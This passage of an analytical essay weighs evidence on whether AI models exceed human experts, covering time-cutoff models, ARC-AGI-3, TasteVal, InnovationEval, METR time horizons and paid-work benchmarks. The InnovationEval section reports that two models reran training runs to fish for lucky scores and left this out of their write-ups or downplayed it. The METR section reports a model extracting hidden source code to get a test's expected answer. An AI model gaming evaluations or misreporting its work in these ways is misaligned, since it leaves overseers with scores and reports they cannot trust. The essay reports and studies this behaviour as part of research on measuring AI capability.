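They also distinguish between rewards that come from the world, such as whether a treatment lowered a patient's blood pressure, and rewards from human raters. By their argument, training on human ratings has a ceiling too, because a system that learns to please raters can't discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate.

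Silver and Sutton's premise is true by definition, since a discovery nobody has made is not in the data. But an imitator might still make one, because the facts needed for it may all be in the data, as they were for the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. Their better argument is historical. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each stage by making predictions and testing them against the world. Researchers can test the part of this argument about imitation by training a model only on old text.

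### Asking a model from the past for later discoveries

According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), Hassabis proposed in February 2026 to train a language model on what people had written by 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to forget later knowledge does not reliably remove it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much that knowledge can inflate a score. It tested an open model from OpenAI on three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones, asking which of two explanations had reinterpreted the evidence. In one episode, distant supernovae looked too dim, and the model had to choose between dark energy and grey dust. The model chose correctly 87% of the time when it could see the names and 48% when the researchers disguised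 them. Guessing would score 50%. Even with the names disguised, the model got relativity right every time, because it could recognise the formula.

Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text, and none has reported a major rediscovery. 张 describes Machina Mirabilis, which the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually failed, mostly imitating the style of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

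A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether it could write Python, a language invented decades later, after seeing a few examples. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved only a small share. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. For its best solution, it was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

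These failures provide little evidence about the ceiling, because the models are weak for other reasons, including errors in the scanned text. In a controlled test, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on raw machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, although simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Talkie also scored below an otherwise identical model trained on modern web text, even after the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. They expect to collect enough old text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Nobody would expect that model to discover general relativity, so its failure to do so would not show what imitation could do at today's scale.

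A success would also be hard to trust, because later facts leak in through misdated books and modern footnotes. Talkie had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Its team had also used Anthropic's Claude models to rate its answers and write practice conversations, which could pass on modern ideas. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) offers a way to check for leaks using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A model without leaks should assign lower probability to descriptions of events after its cutoff than to descriptions of earlier ones, and should be unable to recall the later events when asked.

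Some researchers expect models to fail the test at any scale. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that a modern language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with the assumptions themselves. Einstein had too little data to infer them from patterns, and nobody could have deduced them, because they were the starting point. Zahavy thinks an AI would need to simulate the physical world to do that. The proofs of autumn 2026 don't refute him, because mathematicians had already stated the problems. The proofs resemble Hassabis's test with the present as the cutoff date. Using the present avoids leaks and scarce text, but it does not isolate the effect of imitation.

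### What follows for the ceiling

If Yue and colleagues' finding holds for frontier models, it is evidence against the imitation ceiling. The pretrained model could already write, on rare attempts, the programs that no AtCoder finalist found, and rewards would only have made those programs more likely. Byrnes's partly invented example has the same implication. If a pretrained model has a 0.1% chance of writing a correct proof, 1,000 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of including at least one. If people could not have found that proof, imitation had already given the model an ability beyond theirs, and rewards only made it usable.

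If the gains come from outcome-directed training, as in Sun and colleagues' puzzles, the claim that imitation has a ceiling still holds, but the ceiling no longer limits the system. Like AlphaGo Master, the system started from human examples and passed human level by learning from results. The ceiling would still matter wherever developers cannot check results easily enough to train on them. There, a model would have to rely on imitation and on whatever carries over from its training in mathematics and code. The puzzle experiments suggest that skills learned from rewards carry over much better to similar problems than to new kinds.

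## Unfamiliar tasks and open-ended work

If models beat experts because they reason better in general, they should keep their lead on tasks unlike exams or programming contests. A model playing an unfamiliar game has no specialist's answer to reproduce. Open-ended work, such as designing an experiment or finishing a freelance project, also has no answer key, so developers can't easily reward right answers in training.

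### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based computer games, in March 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no instructions or stated objective. They have to work out the rules by trying actions, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. In earlier versions, solvers had to infer a rule from fixed examples, without interacting with anything.

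The games rely only on basic ideas that nearly everyone shares, so knowing virology or number theory doesn't help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve every game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. Counting actions matters because a program can also win by trying everything. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a method that systematically mapped the game states it reached did much better than language models on the preview games.

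| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | – |

Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026) gives the March score, the best of any model at launch. Mowshowitz gives the November scores in the posts *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

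The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapted setup at every reasoning setting, even with reasoning switched off, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup. Memory therefore made more difference than the amount of thinking per move.

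The same was true of the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, its 7.8% score came from a test that discarded its reasoning after each action. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising older material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it treats every company's models alike, and argues that a future general AI should be able to handle it. But people remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with them.

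### What the early gap seemed to prove

In December 2025, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* described the preview results, 0% for leading models and 100% for people, as a sign of "fundamental limitations" in current approaches. A month later, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) predicted that success would require new AI capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory. In the summer of 2026, ARC Prize (2026) still described the games as hard for current AI, but GPT-6 Astra nearly completed them in September.

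The early gap no longer supports the argument that language models can only rearrange what people have written. The March models did fail, but their failure did not reveal a lasting limit on the approach, and a good part of GPT-5.6 Sol's failure came from how the test handled memory. The rise in scores does not show that imitation alone was enough, because the models tested are finished products whose training may have included other methods. A developer could also write thousands of similar games and train a model on them, giving it practice that the human players did not have.

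Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they won. Astra's notes reduced each game to a shorthand of positions, rules and planned moves. These results are good evidence that a model can learn the rules of a small new world faster than a typical person, and breadth of knowledge doesn't explain them. But the human players were ordinary members of the public, so the baseline is a lower standard than the average expert, and skilled puzzle-solvers might have beaten Astra. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

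Some models can now also improve with practice at a longer game. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first models to get substantially better over ten plays of a board game.

### Choosing which experiment to run

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared models with researchers on what scientists call taste, the skill of knowing which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. They wrote eight machine-learning problems with no solutions online, on subjects such as choosing training data. The same coding assistant, Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the experiments each participant proposed, without knowing whether the participant was a person or a model. Participants had 40 hours on one graphics processor and 120 hours overall.

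The 24 human experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4–16 hours reading the relevant literature before starting, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

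The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 processor-hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Of these models, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because results varied greatly from task to task. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per run on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

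This comparison uses the best human on each question, which is Cunningham's hardest standard, but the panel had only about three people per task. It slightly favors the humans, because it takes their best attempt and averages the model's six. Breadth across fields shouldn't have helped the models much either, because the experts worked on their own subjects and had just read up on them.

The models' winning ideas were mostly combinations of existing ones. A model with web search sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty and found none with a component missing from the published literature. It also found none in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human submissions were no more inventive, with 20% following a known recipe, 72% combining published components and 8% changing one of them. The lack of inventions may therefore be due more to the limit of 40 processor-hours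 than to the models' abilities.

Models did worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest humans began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to combine several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

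The models' lead also depended on having a clear score to aim for. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks to hide how they would score the work, which is usually unknown in real research. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so 0.54 is a lower bound on the model's multiplier if the score were hidden from both.

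The rate of progress also depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months, while the quality of their final results relative to the expert's has doubled only every 14.6 months. How soon models reach expert-level results is improving much faster than how good their final results are.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI gave models a harder research problem in a test called InnovationEval. Each model had to invent a method for training language models that would beat a strong existing method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human standard was SDPO, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had 3,000 processor-hours and no internet access.

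By a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. The method seemed to be adapted from earlier ones that Sol knew. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Both models knew the better scores were noise. They were pursuing a higher score rather than a real improvement, a habit that Byrnes and others associate with outcome-directed training.

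Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several poor results. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. Knowing the idea was not enough, so a lack of ideas can't fully explain why the first two models failed. They also had trouble carrying out a long project.

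The human standard here is also unusually high. The test compares two models with SDPO, a published method that worked, and ignores all the researchers who tried to improve training that year and failed. A fairer baseline would be what several research teams could achieve with 3,000 processor-hours and no knowledge of SDPO. Most of them might also fall well short.

In a Princeton project called CRUX, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had originally worked on those questions graded the resulting papers and rejected both. MINT Research discusses the project alongside its account of the ARC results.

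### Long tasks and paid work

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, using the method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert takes on each task, most of which involve software, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, but it doesn't necessarily work for 27 hours itself.

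That is the longest horizon in the November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it is now doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

Estimates of a model's time horizon are much less certain than the trend across models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says that METR has more often had to guess the human times for the longest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that errors in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed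 the doubling time by less than 10%. METR had averaged only successful human attempts, and counting the failed ones raised the models' horizons by 28–47%.

Cheating makes some time horizons hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) reported that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted attempts in which the model exploited the test. In one attempt, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

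A time horizon measures reliability as much as reasoning. Suppose a model makes mistakes that ruin the task at a constant rate, and has a 50% chance of finishing a 27-hour task. It would have a 97.5% chance of getting through each hour without such a mistake, but a less than 2% chance of finishing a 160-hour task, about a month's work. Its reasoning in any given hour could be as good as an expert's, but an expert would notice and fix more of the mistakes.

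The Remote Labor Index uses real paid freelance projects and measures how often people judge an AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. If judges rarely call a tie, an AI as good as the professionals would score about 50%, because each would produce the better work about half the time. Fable 5.2 is therefore close to matching a typical professional on average, although it could still fail nearly every project of some kinds.

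Models that lead on tests can still fall short on workplace tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index of general ability.

### Weaker reasoning or missing context

Some of these failures probably have little to do with reasoning. A model may not know things an employee would, such as which colleague to ask or what the last report looked like. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a model can gain a lot just by keeping its own reasoning, so a poor score on a long task may reflect the software around the model. TasteVal's results also improved with effort. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its multiplier was 1.38 times as high, though the result was also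 consistent with no effect.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument takes no special tools and little stamina, and most of what a reader needs is on the page, so a shortfall there looks more like weaker judgement than a lack of tools or stamina. This evidence is not conclusive, because if the correct scores were themselves human opinions, a model could lose points for disagreeing with people who were wrong.

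Both tests involve work that no program can check, where outcome-directed training is hardest to apply. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. If models reasoned better than experts in general, their lead should not shrink so much when answers can't be checked. But people also do worse without clear feedback, and few studies measure how much worse. Repeating TasteVal's hidden-score tasks with human experts would show whether models' performance drops more than people's.
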